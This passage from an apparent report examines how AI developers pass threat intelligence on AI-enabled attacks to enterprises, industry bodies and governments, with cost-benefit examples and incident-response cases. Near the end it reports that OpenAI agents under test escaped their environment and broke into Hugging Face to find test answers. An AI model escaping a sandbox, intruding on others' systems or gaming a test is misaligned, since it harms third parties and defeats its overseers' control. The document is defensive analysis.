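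Vendors also send information back to the developer. When Dragos joined Project Glasswing, it agreed to contribute findings to Anthropic's combined reporting on the programme. *Nozomi joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing on OT security* (Tarre, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for Nozomi to give Anthropic research insights. Both companies also promised to share what they learned with other defenders. If several vendors report the same weakness, Anthropic could recognise an industry-wide problem that each vendor had taken for a fault at one plant.

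| Channel | What the developer provides | What the vendor adds | What reaches the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon's report | Techniques that banned attackers asked about | Evidence of how breaches began | Public statistics, more than six months after the last breach |
| OpenAI's Daybreak partners | Use of its cyber models and technical help | Customers' traffic and alerts, and its own analysts | Protections, lists of urgent flaws or a finished service |
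| Anthropic's infrastructure programme | Models, engineers and threat research | Knowledge of industrial equipment | Help with finding and fixing flaws |

The threat research is the least defined part of Anthropic's offer. Neither Sabin nor Johnson specifies whether partners get indicators, descriptions of attackers' behaviour or early copies of public reports. A utility could ask which of these its vendor receives, how soon, and whether the vendor may pass them on. Sabin adds that Anthropic did not specify who would pay to use the models, or how partners would test and install fixes without interrupting a utility's service. The programme is starting with a small group of providers, so most utilities will have to wait for what Anthropic learns from that group.

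### When the source of the warning also sells the remedy

AI developers and security vendors profit when customers worry about AI attacks. The signatories of the August 2026 open letter on cyber threats included AI developers, cloud providers and security companies. Axios reports that the letter called for tools to make "AI-powered defense accessible and deployable for critical infrastructure operators". Many of the signatories compete in that market.

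ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* makes the argument more pointedly. It calls Glasswing Anthropic's "most concrete enterprise moat", meaning an advantage competitors would struggle to copy, and links the programme to the company's plans to go public. The timing is weak evidence of motive, since Anthropic would have had reasons to fix important software anyway. But a bank that relies on Mythos to protect its systems would probably find it harder to leave Anthropic, whatever the company intended.

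Developers also have a reason to play down some threats. A report that Claude helped a criminal break into 17 organisations advertises the need for defence, but it also embarrasses Anthropic. A developer could therefore exaggerate what attackers in general can do with AI while understating how often its own safeguards fail, and customers should watch for both.

Developers and vendors have something to sell, but they also hold the best evidence, and a customer that ignored them would miss most of what is known about AI attacks. They also sometimes publish findings that hurt sales. Verizon sells security services, but it reported that AI had not yet made many new kinds of attack possible and that basic measures still mattered most.

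Agreement between companies may be weaker evidence than it looks, though. Accenture, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and PwC belong to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's partner programmes. If one of them confirms a developer's warning, it is endorsing a supplier whose models it uses in services it sells. SpecterOps, which helped AISI build the network that the Astra models broke into, is also an OpenAI partner. This partnership does not undermine AISI's result, because the institute is a government body and published the test conditions.

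Companies could copy how Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) handled their conflicts of interest in *AI Security Priorities*. The paper draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts, who ranked better sharing of threat information and incidents second among measures to improve AI security. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells AI security testing, and they listed which recommendations could bring it more business. Reviewers with no financial interest read this list, then checked whether the methods or conclusions favoured Irregular. A developer could publish a similar statement with each threat report.

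Until they do, customers can check a lot themselves. Suppose a vendor tells a bank that AI-assisted attacks on its customers have quadrupled and that its new product stops them. The bank should first ask for the numbers, because a rise from 3 attacks to 12 among 10,000 customers is also a fourfold increase. It should also ask how the vendor knew the attackers used AI, and look for evidence from someone who is not a partner of the same developer. If a figure comes from another company's report, the bank should find the original, as the confusion over Verizon's 31% shows.

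The bank can then test the product on its own records. If the bank hired penetration testers in the spring, the vendor can run its detection rules on the logs from those weeks. The bank knows what the testers did, so it can count how many of their steps the product detects and how many false alarms it raises. It should also run its existing product on the same logs to see what the new one adds. The results would be much better evidence than a demonstration the vendor designed, though they would not prove that the product can stop every AI agent.

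The bank should also ask what it could do without buying anything. In its report on the hotel attacks, Microsoft promoted its own security products but also advised customers to block device-code sign-in, which they could do regardless of which products they bought. A warning without such advice may still be true, but the bank should check it more carefully.

### What members of the Frontier Model Forum share

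The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, runs a more direct exchange of threat information, but enterprise customers are not part of it. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the forum director's June testimony to Congress, lists the six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their voluntary sharing agreement covers serious risks such as advanced cyberattacks and biological weapons.

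Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement that covers vulnerabilities, threats, and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities and threats concern attacks on the AI models themselves. The announcement gives corrupted training data as an example of a vulnerability, and attackers' methods and indicators as examples of threat information. Capabilities of concern include a model's ability to attack networks and to act without human control.

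If Anthropic discovers a new jailbreak, it can warn OpenAI before attackers try it on ChatGPT. Even before the agreement, the forum had arranged for members to hear about some of Anthropic's jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat reports. A hospital benefits if the warning makes ChatGPT harder to misuse, but the hospital does not learn who was behind the jailbreak or what they planned to attack.

The forum's results are hard to judge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published about a year after the agreement, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, which the forum credits with helping them protect their models. The forum also used the agreement to develop guidance on requests that could serve either attackers or defenders. But the update gives no count of warnings, no delivery times and no example of an attack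 that a warning prevented. Publishing the jailbreaks would help attackers, but the forum could publish totals and average delays without revealing them.

The forum plans to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other developers of advanced AI. This could close some gaps, because an attacker banned by all six members could still turn to a company outside the group. The forum also intends to build channels to governments and other "relevant stakeholders" where needed, and to share some tools that are too sensitive to publish. Enterprise customers or their industry bodies might eventually count as stakeholders, but the forum has not promised to include them.

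Three of the members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell cloud services, and Google and Microsoft run large security businesses. The public description does not address whether their security teams may use information shared through the forum to protect customers. Allowing them to block shared indicators automatically, without revealing the source, would help customers and keep the details within the member firms. It would also favour customers of those three companies over everyone else.

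### An AI-ISAC or the existing industry centres

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis centre for AI (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC built around a technology instead of an industry, and that it would spread information about AI threats across all critical industries. Gold Eagle collects software flaws, while the AI-ISAC would also cover incidents and attackers' methods.

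The AI information-sharing centre does not appear to have opened. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" was still going through government and that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that officials were considering several options and did not want to duplicate what companies already had.

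Later events have not clarified the plan. By November, the White House had set up an AI task force to deal with cyber risks, among other things, but had left CISA out of public discussions about it. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports that experts worry the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Such reports would inform the government, but someone would still need to send warnings back to operators.

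A separate proposal would make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. Johnson (2026) explains in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that this would give the industry access to federal services and help protect models and data centres. The new sector might also be a suitable place for an AI-ISAC. But an AI-ISAC set up mainly to defend Anthropic's data centres would not necessarily warn a hospital that someone was using Claude to attack it.

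Meserole argued in his June testimony for strengthening existing channels, including the ISACs, because building on trusted relationships is faster than creating a new institution. He also wanted clearer guidance on antitrust and export-control law, and a focus on useful warnings rather than large volumes of data. His forum is one of those channels, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the AI-ISAC's slow progress supports his point about speed.

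OpenAI is already working with one centre, the Multi-State ISAC, which serves American state and local governments. The Center for Internet Security (2026) announced their pilot on 3 September. SC Media reports that participants will use OpenAI's technology to find flaws and decide which to fix first, as local governments take on more of their own defence after changes in federal support for the Multi-State ISAC. Like Daybreak, the pilot gives participants AI tools but not OpenAI's intelligence on attackers.

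The existing ISACs have a clear advantage over an AI-ISAC for warnings about a particular industry. If a developer catches someone asking a model how to disable a certain infusion pump, Health-ISAC can reach hospitals and find people who know whether staff can safely disconnect it. An AI-ISAC would have to learn which hospitals use the pump and win their trust. The existing centres may also get faster. Cybersecurity Dive's *ISACs confront AI’s promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing* reports that Health-ISAC was looking at using AI to speed up its alerts, and that the National Council of ISACs was considering a cross-industry working group on AI.

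A new centre would be more useful for threats that affect every industry, such as an attack agent that works on any company's cloud accounts. It could also reduce paperwork. If six developers each needed a separate agreement with 20 industry ISACs, they would have to negotiate 120. If each developer and each ISAC signed one agreement with an AI-ISAC instead, 26 would be enough. Its staff could specialise in interpreting evidence from AI models, which few industry centres could afford to do alone. However, a slow decision or a break-in at the AI-ISAC would affect everyone who depended on it.

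The best design would probably have the AI-ISAC supply intelligence to the existing centres instead of recruiting hospitals and banks itself. It could work out how a new attack agent behaves and send one description to all the centres, and each could add advice for its own industry. But going through the AI-ISAC adds time, so a developer that finds a list of hospitals in an attacker's prompts should call Health-ISAC directly.

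## Using developer information to plan defences

When a company receives a warning, someone there has to decide whether to change anything. A warning that comes too late or is wrong can do more harm than good.

### Which decisions the information changes

Misuse intelligence mainly guides detection and threat hunting (searching a company's records for intruders who have not triggered an alert). After reading about the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, a company could list the employees who had travelled since February, check their accounts for device-code sign-ins and search its logs for the attackers' old servers.

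The NCSC's November post on AI-driven attacks, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), gives detection teams similar material about attack frameworks, software that lets an AI agent carry out much of an intrusion. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents search exhaustively and learn from their failures at once, but are noisy. A company could therefore set an alert for any source that tries dozens of different weaknesses within an hour, and have someone monitor it overnight. The agents can also find a forgotten key in minutes, so a hunting team might look for its company's forgotten keys first. The NCSC warns that later frameworks may be quieter, in which case the alert would need replacing.

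Readers can also draw conclusions that misuse intelligence doesn't support. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the 832-account study, advises companies to stop assuming that unskilled attackers pose little risk, which follows from the study. The firm also advises companies to list every AI agent connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to other software, because it says attackers are already targeting these connections. But in the case it cites, the attackers used MCP to turn Claude Code into an attack platform and did not break in through a victim's MCP connections. Listing agents may be a good idea, but this case is no reason to put it ahead of other work.

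Information about what AI models can do helps companies set security budgets and deadlines. After the AI Security Institute tested the Astra models, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC thinks any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. Suppose a company decided in 2024 to keep an unsupported file server until 2029 because a skilled attacker would need weeks to break into it. The company's reason for keeping the server no longer holds, even though nobody has attacked it since.

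The NCSC also expects open models to reach comparable cyber abilities during 2027, and wants companies to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days. Patching that quickly is a budget decision as well as a technical one, because it means paying someone to be on call at weekends. Given the 2027 date, a company that can replace only one old system next year should probably choose one that faces the internet. For critical infrastructure, RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports an NCSC assessment that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology. A water company that needs three years to replace its control systems is already late, and should spend some of the money on isolating them.

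Vulnerability findings help companies decide which patches to install first, and this order matters more as the number of patches grows. In May, the NCSC told organisations in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) to get ready for fixes to decades of accumulated flaws. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that by November the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, was describing single updates that fixed hundreds of flaws, and a month in which the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand.

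Severity ratings are a poor guide to the order on their own. Imagine that a company receives these three patches on a Monday and can install one a day:

| Patch | Rating | What else the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Records database | Critical | Only a model has rated it, and nobody can reach the database from outside |
| Remote-access gateway | High | A person has confirmed the flaw, and a model has written a working exploit |
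| Website plug-in | Medium | Attackers are already using the flaw |

The database comes first if the company goes by rating alone. With the extra details, the company would switch off the plug-in on Monday morning, patch the gateway that day and leave the database until Wednesday. A developer can help by including those details when it passes on a finding.

### A warning with 30 days' notice

The value of acting on a warning can be estimated with a simple formula:

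**expected benefit = (*p* × *q* × *L*) − *C***

Here *p* is the probability that the warning applies to the company, *q* is the probability of finishing the work within the lead time, *L* is the loss the work would avoid, and *C* is the cost of acting. The false-alarm rate is 1 − *p*.

Tarnbrook is an invented distributor of machine parts, and every number in its case is illustrative. On 1 March, its security vendor passes on a developer's warning that in 30 days attackers will be able to download a model that can break into a common type of remote-access gateway without human help. Tarnbrook has one of these gateways and plans to replace it next year. Replacing it in March would cost an extra $60,000 in overtime and contractors.

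If the warning applies and Tarnbrook does nothing, it has a 10% chance of a break-in before the planned replacement. A break-in would cost $4 million, so the expected loss is $400,000. A new gateway would remove three-quarters of that loss, so *L* is $300,000. Tarnbrook thinks there is a 50% chance that the warning is a false alarm, because the model may arrive much later or fail against Tarnbrook's version of the gateway. Tarnbrook has an 80% chance of finishing the work in time. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.8 × $300,000 − $60,000, or $60,000.

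The next table shows how the result changes with the lead time and the false-alarm rate, assuming Tarnbrook has a 20% chance of finishing with 7 days' notice, 50% with 14, 80% with 30 and 95% with 60.

| Lead time (illustrative) | 20% false alarms | 50% false alarms | 80% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −$12,000 | −$30,000 | −$48,000 |
| 14 days | $60,000 | $15,000 | −$30,000 |
| 30 days | $132,000 | $60,000 | −$12,000 |
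| 60 days | $168,000 | $82,500 | −$3,000 |

With 30 days' notice, the work pays for itself as long as fewer than 75% of warnings are false alarms. With 7 days, it would break even only if none were. The notice period starts when Tarnbrook receives the warning, so if the vendor had spent 16 of the 30 days checking it, the expected benefit at a 50% false-alarm rate would have dropped from $60,000 to $15,000.

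Tarnbrook might prefer to wait for confirmation. Suppose the developer can confirm after 16 days whether the warning applies. Half the time, it would be a false alarm and Tarnbrook would spend nothing. The other half, Tarnbrook would start with 14 days left and expect to gain $90,000. Waiting therefore has an expected gain of $45,000, less than the $60,000 from starting at once. If 80% of warnings were false alarms, waiting would be better, with an expected gain of $18,000 compared with an expected loss of $12,000 from starting at once. A company therefore needs some idea of how reliable a source is to decide whether to act immediately or wait.

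Cheap measures make sense even when a warning is doubtful. Tarnbrook could restrict the gateway to company laptops for $5,000. The work takes two days, so it has a 95% chance of finishing in time even with a week's notice. If the warning is right and the work is done in time, the restriction would avoid $100,000 of the expected loss. At an 80% false-alarm rate, the net benefit is 0.2 × 0.95 × $100,000 − $5,000, or $14,000. But because the restriction already prevents some of the loss, replacing the gateway early becomes less valuable. With 30 days' notice and a 50% false-alarm rate, the value of early replacement falls from $60,000 to $20,000.

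The formula undervalues late work because it gives no value to replacing the gateway on day 31, even though few attackers would strike on the first possible day. It also leaves out how a false alarm reduces trust in the next warning. The least reliable input is probably the 10% chance of a break-in. If the true figure were 3%, the loss avoided would fall to $90,000, and replacing the gateway in March would lose $24,000 on average. Tarnbrook should therefore try several values before it spends the money. Its false-alarm rate is also a guess, and published research can only partly improve on it.

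### How good threat intelligence has proved to be

Most studies of threat intelligence quality examine lists of indicators from security vendors and public feeds. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) compared public and private feeds in *Reading the Tea leaves*, using measures including volume, delay, accuracy and coverage. According to *Software Updates Strategies* (2022), they found that most of the feeds did not overlap and many indicators were false positives.

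Paid threat intelligence can also be incomplete and late. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors and found that their indicators barely overlapped with each other or with those in four large open feeds. Even for 22 attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%. When an indicator appeared in both vendors' feeds, the slower vendor listed it about a month later on average.

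A low overlap could mean that each vendor sees only a small part of what attackers do. If two vendors drew their indicators at random from the same pool, and one had 3% of the other's indicators, it would probably have about 3% of the whole pool. Real vendors have different customers in different countries, which also lowers the overlap, so each may see considerably more than 3%. Wrongly listed addresses lower the overlap too, since two vendors are unlikely to list the same innocent address. Whatever the cause, a company that finds no match between its logs and one vendor's list has learned little about whether it is safe.

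*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) interprets the same overlap figures as a sign that paid feeds add little. That seems backwards, because a feed with no overlap could add a great deal if its contents are accurate and relevant. The study did not test paid feeds, but its own measurements are more useful to a company with a small budget. Free research published by leading security vendors accounted for 29.6 percentage points of coverage. Without it, the best remaining source was the US government's US-CERT, at 27.8%.

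The relevance of shared threat data may matter more than its volume. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied a large community that shared threat data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing defences already covered 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist when it listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The community added most where the attacks were new and its members were all looking for the same thing. A developer's reports on AI misuse might be valuable for the same reason, though nobody appears to have measured this.

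New sources can also report some indicators earlier than existing feeds, even if they are slower for most. *TIBlender* (2026) collected indicators from social media for 31 days and compared them with six public feeds. Of the 1,126 that also appeared in a feed, the system found 18.7% first. Many others did not appear in any of the feeds, but the study notes that this does not show they were malicious. Someone has to check an indicator that only one source has, because it may be an early discovery or a mistake.

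Companies often respond to gaps by buying more feeds. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) cites a study in which defenders used 7.7 intelligence providers on average, and warns that the many false positives that result make it harder to respond to real threats. The 14 customers whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed in 2020, all security professionals, worried less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time, and mostly judged providers informally. Judged by time saved, Microsoft's ready-made searches for the hotel attackers may have been more useful to many companies than a longer list of servers.

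None of these studies measures AI developers' reports separately. The 2019 and 2020 studies predate such reports. The August 2026 study includes research from Microsoft and Google's Mandiant, but Anthropic and OpenAI are not among its named vendors. The studies also contain little about capability information, which can be wrong in other ways, for instance about when a model will arrive.

A company can collect better evidence by recording when each warning arrived, whether it applied to any of the company's systems, how many hours staff spent on it and what they changed. If 10 of 40 warnings in a year applied, the false-alarm rate would be 75%, the point at which Tarnbrook's 30-day project only breaks even. Forty warnings are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the records would show which sources waste the most staff time.

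### What governments and industry asked companies to do

Two public appeals in the summer of 2026 told companies to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. On 22 June, the cyber agency heads of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says that AI will transform attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months." On 27 August, more than 100 organisations published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* gives a later count of about 150 signatories.

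| Area | Five Eyes statement, June | Open letter, August |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched software | Patch faster, and decide which updates come first | Fix the most dangerous weaknesses and check that the fixes work |
| Old systems | Deal with unsupported systems, and disconnect what need not be exposed | Upgrade or replace them, or add other protections where patching would disrupt essential services |
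| Access | Require strong authentication and review permissions regularly | Give each user and program only the access it needs |
| Use of AI | Use it to find flaws, spot unusual behaviour and respond faster | Use cheaper models widely and the strongest ones for the hardest problems |
| Leadership | Make sure that protections will work in a real incident | Treat defence as urgently as an incident, second only to critical business operations |

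The advice is sensible but mostly familiar, and the Five Eyes agencies admit that the actions they recommend "are not new". Neither document specifies which system a particular company should fix first or by what date. In September, David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that autonomous AI defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. A company could heed this warning and still follow the advice on AI by letting a model search for flaws and draft fixes, while a person decides whether to install them.

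The letter also asks security companies to share threat intelligence and tested response plans, and to judge their progress by how many organisations they protect and how quickly they contain attacks. Those are better measures than the number of indicators in a feed. The letter asks AI developers to share "credible threat assessments" with governments, security partners and open-source maintainers, but it does not list enterprise customers.

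Sabin (2026), in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, notes that the letter's signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. TechInformed adds that the letter does not specify who will supply the money and support it calls for, and that some signatories used it to point to their own products. A company can reasonably use the letter to persuade its board that the problem is urgent, but should not plan on receiving the help it describes.

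The Five Eyes warning shows how hard it can be to tell whether a warning is a false alarm. Three months later, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. In early November, experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Then, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. A manager who cancelled the extra security work in late September because attacks did not seem to be rising would have done so just as they were increasing.

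On these dates, the warning gave companies about ten weeks before the rise began. Its timeline of months was right, but it was less clearly right about the cause. The agencies had written about frontier models, while the NCSC attributed the rise largely to attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. A company that had prepared only for attacks by the newest models might have been watching for the wrong attacks. Closing unneeded connections and tightening access controls would have given better protection against both kinds.

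### Does special intelligence matter if the basics are missing?

In November, the NCSC wrote that "nearly everything" it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice", a finding that makes threat intelligence harder to sell. None of the weaknesses was new, and Martin quotes the NCSC as saying that the agents' tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to." Even strong models often exploit simple mistakes. When models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

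On this view, a company that buys another threat feed before it turns on strong authentication is wasting its money. Tarnbrook's figures support this view, since a $5,000 restriction on the gateway removed much of the reason to act on the warning. Good basic security also protects against attacks that no developer has noticed, including those by people running open models on their own hardware.

However, the finding covers only attacks that the NCSC has seen, and quieter attackers are less likely to be in its sample. It also covers a period when many attackers used cheap models. In AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network that followed many good practices, although Zorz notes that nobody was responding to alerts. The NCSC does not claim that the basics will stop every future attack.

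The advice is also old. Around 2018, Computer Weekly's *UK businesses urged to ensure they do cyber security basics* quoted Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director: "If they do nothing else, they should do the basics." He said basic measures would have prevented or greatly reduced almost all the incidents the agency had investigated in the previous year. In 2026, RUSI quoted the agency's chief executive as still seeing "far too many significant incidents" because the fundamentals were missing. Companies have plainly heard the advice, but many have not managed to follow all of it, perhaps because "the basics" can mean hundreds of separate jobs for a small team.

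Intelligence can help such a team decide which patches to install first. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a company has 500 patches waiting and can install 20 a day. One of them fixes a flaw that attackers will start using in three days. If the team installs patches in random order, it has a 12% chance of installing the right one in time. Now suppose a warning narrows the urgent patches to 50, and that such shortlists include the right patch 80% of the time. The team can install all 50 in two and a half days, so its chance rises to about 80%.

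This argument is stronger when AI speeds up attacks, because the order of patching then matters more. When attackers needed a month to turn a patch into an exploit, the same team could have installed all 500 patches first. But faster attacks are also a reason to improve basic defences. A company that could safely install all 500 patches within a day would not need the shortlist, and would be protected even when the shortlist was wrong. Intelligence about priorities is therefore most valuable to companies that have started on the basics but cannot finish them quickly.

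Much of that intelligence is free, including the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting and the warnings from the Five Eyes and NCSC. A company with two security staff would probably do better to spend its time on those sources and automatic updates than on a private feed from an AI developer, even if it were offered one. A private warning is more useful to a bank or power company that has people ready to act on it within days and can't simply switch off whatever might be vulnerable.

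## Using developer information in incident response

A company can plan its defences with information that is months old, but during an attack it needs facts within hours. An AI developer may know when the attacker was active, which systems they targeted and what they took. Those facts will reach the company in time only if the developer knows whom to call and the person who answers believes the caller.

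### Sharing, reporting and response

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one. Events from 2026 illustrate each of them:

| Activity | Purpose | Timing | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Learning from one another and preventing incidents | Ongoing | Among all participants | OpenAI publishes lessons from its agents' break-in at Hugging Face |
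| Incident reporting | Letting an authority oversee safety and security | After an incident, within a set period | Usually from a company to an authority | Anthropic tells South Korea's privacy regulator about a data leak |
| Incident response | Containing the damage and recovering | In real time | Depends on the case | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare stolen credentials |

The forum lists industry, researchers and government as the parties to information sharing. It lists "affected parties" only under incident response, so an enterprise customer is clearly included only after an incident. The forum's agreement lets members use shared information to prepare their response plans, but none of its nine permitted uses mentions warning a company that is under attack.

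Confusing the three activities can slow all of them. If warning a customer about a suspicious account started a legal reporting deadline, a developer's lawyers might delay the warning until they were certain. The forum also warns against deadlines that assume a company already knows the cause of an incident. Its members would have to write these reports, so they have an interest in loose deadlines. But an early report that names the wrong cause could mislead other defenders.

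Reporting an incident to an authority does not by itself help anyone respond to it. In the South Korean case, Anthropic told the regulator a week before it told the customers.

### What each side knows

The developer's information complements the company's in three common situations:

| Situation | What the developer can supply | What the company must supply | What may get in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
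| An attacker uses a model against the company | When the accounts were active, which systems they targeted, what data they handled and where they sent it | Whether the attack worked, and what the affected systems held | Other victims' data in the same conversations, or a police request to wait |
| An attacker steals the company's AI key | When, from where and for what someone used the key | Which program uses the key, when it normally runs and who had a copy | Deleted records, or the company's requests mixed with the attacker's |
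| The developer is breached, or its agents cause harm | What the intruder or agents reached, and which credentials to cancel | Its own logs, and what it had stored with the developer | Legal advice, a police investigation or the developer's fear of a lawsuit |

GTG-50014, an example of the first situation, is Anthropic's label for several groups of criminals, probably affiliates of the ShinyHunters collective, who used Claude to steal data and then threatened to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. A company that receives such a threat needs to know quickly whether it is real. The company's logs may show a large transfer but not what was in it, while the developer may have a record of the attacker asking a model to sort the files.

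The developer can also prevent mistakes during recovery. The French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties tampered with one victim's backups, so restoring the website from them would have infected it again. A developer that has seen the attacker alter the backups can warn the victim, which might otherwise discover this only after the second infection.

Some connections are almost impossible for a victim to make alone. One of the GTG-50014 attackers claimed to have received rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security bugs to two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. The staff who paid may have thought the attacker was a helpful researcher. If the claim is true, the developer could tell them that the researcher and the extortionist were the same person.

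The company still has to check what the developer tells it. At an energy company, the attackers claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic could pass on that claim, but only the energy company's engineers could test whether the access worked and shut it off.

Deciding whom to warn is harder when the victim has customers of its own. One affiliate broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The provider knows whom to call at each one, but it may delay because the news is embarrassing. Warning all 200 directly would save time, but the developer might misread the attacker's files and alarm companies that had lost nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the provider first and give it a day to start warning its customers. If it didn't, the developer could contact those whose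 accounts were still at risk.

The developer usually can't share the attacker's full conversations, because they may contain other victims' passwords or personal data. The company should therefore ask for specific facts, such as the times of activity with their time zone, the names of compromised accounts and the addresses the attacker sent data to. The developer can extract these quickly, and they are more useful to a responder than full transcripts.

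### Three weeks with a stolen AI key

Criminals value a company's AI key because they can sell it or use it to run attacks that are billed to the company and appear to come from it. The company's first sign of trouble might therefore be the AI developer suspending its account for hacking.

In several GTG-50014 intrusions, the criminals got a target's AI keys from its software suppliers. They used one key for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed another company's systems, continued attacking a non-profit and worked on a website for selling stolen card details. The key's owner might have had no trace of this in its security logs, because the theft happened at a supplier and the attackers could send their requests straight to Anthropic.

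Anthropic's figures from different GTG-50014 intrusions can be combined into a timeline. No single company went through all of these stages:

| Time | What the attackers did | How an alert from the developer would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 hours | Turned one stolen developer token into full control of a company's cloud systems | Only if it arrived within minutes and someone was ready to cancel the token |
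| "Hours" after first access | Began stealing data in bulk from an enterprise software company | It might have stopped part of the theft |
| About 34 hours | Copied over 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens from more than 40 companies | The companies could have cancelled the tokens before anyone used them |
| About 3 weeks | Used a stolen AI key to attack other organisations | The owner could have cancelled the key, and the new targets could have prepared |
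| After the theft | Demanded money and threatened to publish the data | The victim could have checked what the attackers really had |

An alert would therefore have been more likely to shorten the attacks that followed than to stop the first theft. If the owner of the AI key had received a warning after two days and cancelled the key at once, the attackers would have lost about 19 of their 21 days. They might have switched to another stolen key, but they could no longer have disguised their activity as that company's.

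Stopping a three-hour takeover is much harder. Suppose the developer needs an hour to notice the attack and another to find a contact at the company, which then takes 90 minutes to check the caller's identity and cancel the token. The token is cancelled half an hour after the takeover ends. If an agreed contact and a quick identity check cut the last two steps to 15 minutes each, the company cancels it after an hour and a half, while the attackers are still working. These delays are hypothetical, but the company and the developer can shorten the last two without better detection.

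The company may notice a stolen key before the developer does, because it knows, for example, that its booking assistant never sends requests at three in the morning from a server abroad. It can limit the damage by giving each program its own key, so that it can cancel one without stopping the other programs. It can also set a spending limit for each program and, where the developer allows it, restrict the addresses that may use each key.

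Cancelling the stolen key may not remove the attacker. The GTG-50014 attackers created new cloud keys inside victims' accounts, forged sign-in sessions and installed backdoors to keep their access after victims changed their passwords. The company should look for every credential created since the first known access, and ask the developer whether it has records of the attacker creating any.

Evidence is also difficult to share after someone misuses a key. The key's owner will want proof that it did not attack the French retailer, and the retailer will want to know what the attackers took. But the developer's record may contain both the retailer's stolen data and the owner's confidential business information. The developer could give each a separate extract, or let an outside investigator see the whole record and write a summary for both.

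If the developer keeps no prompts, there may be little to extract. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring, which could at least raise an alarm while an attacker is using a stolen key. A company with zero data retention should keep its own log of the requests its programs send. It can then compare the log with the usage on its bill and investigate any use that appears only on the bill.

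### How Hugging Face learned that the attacker was OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) show how long the two companies took to realise that they were investigating the same incident:

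| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to unusual activity by its own agents |
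| 20 July | The companies compared evidence, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report |

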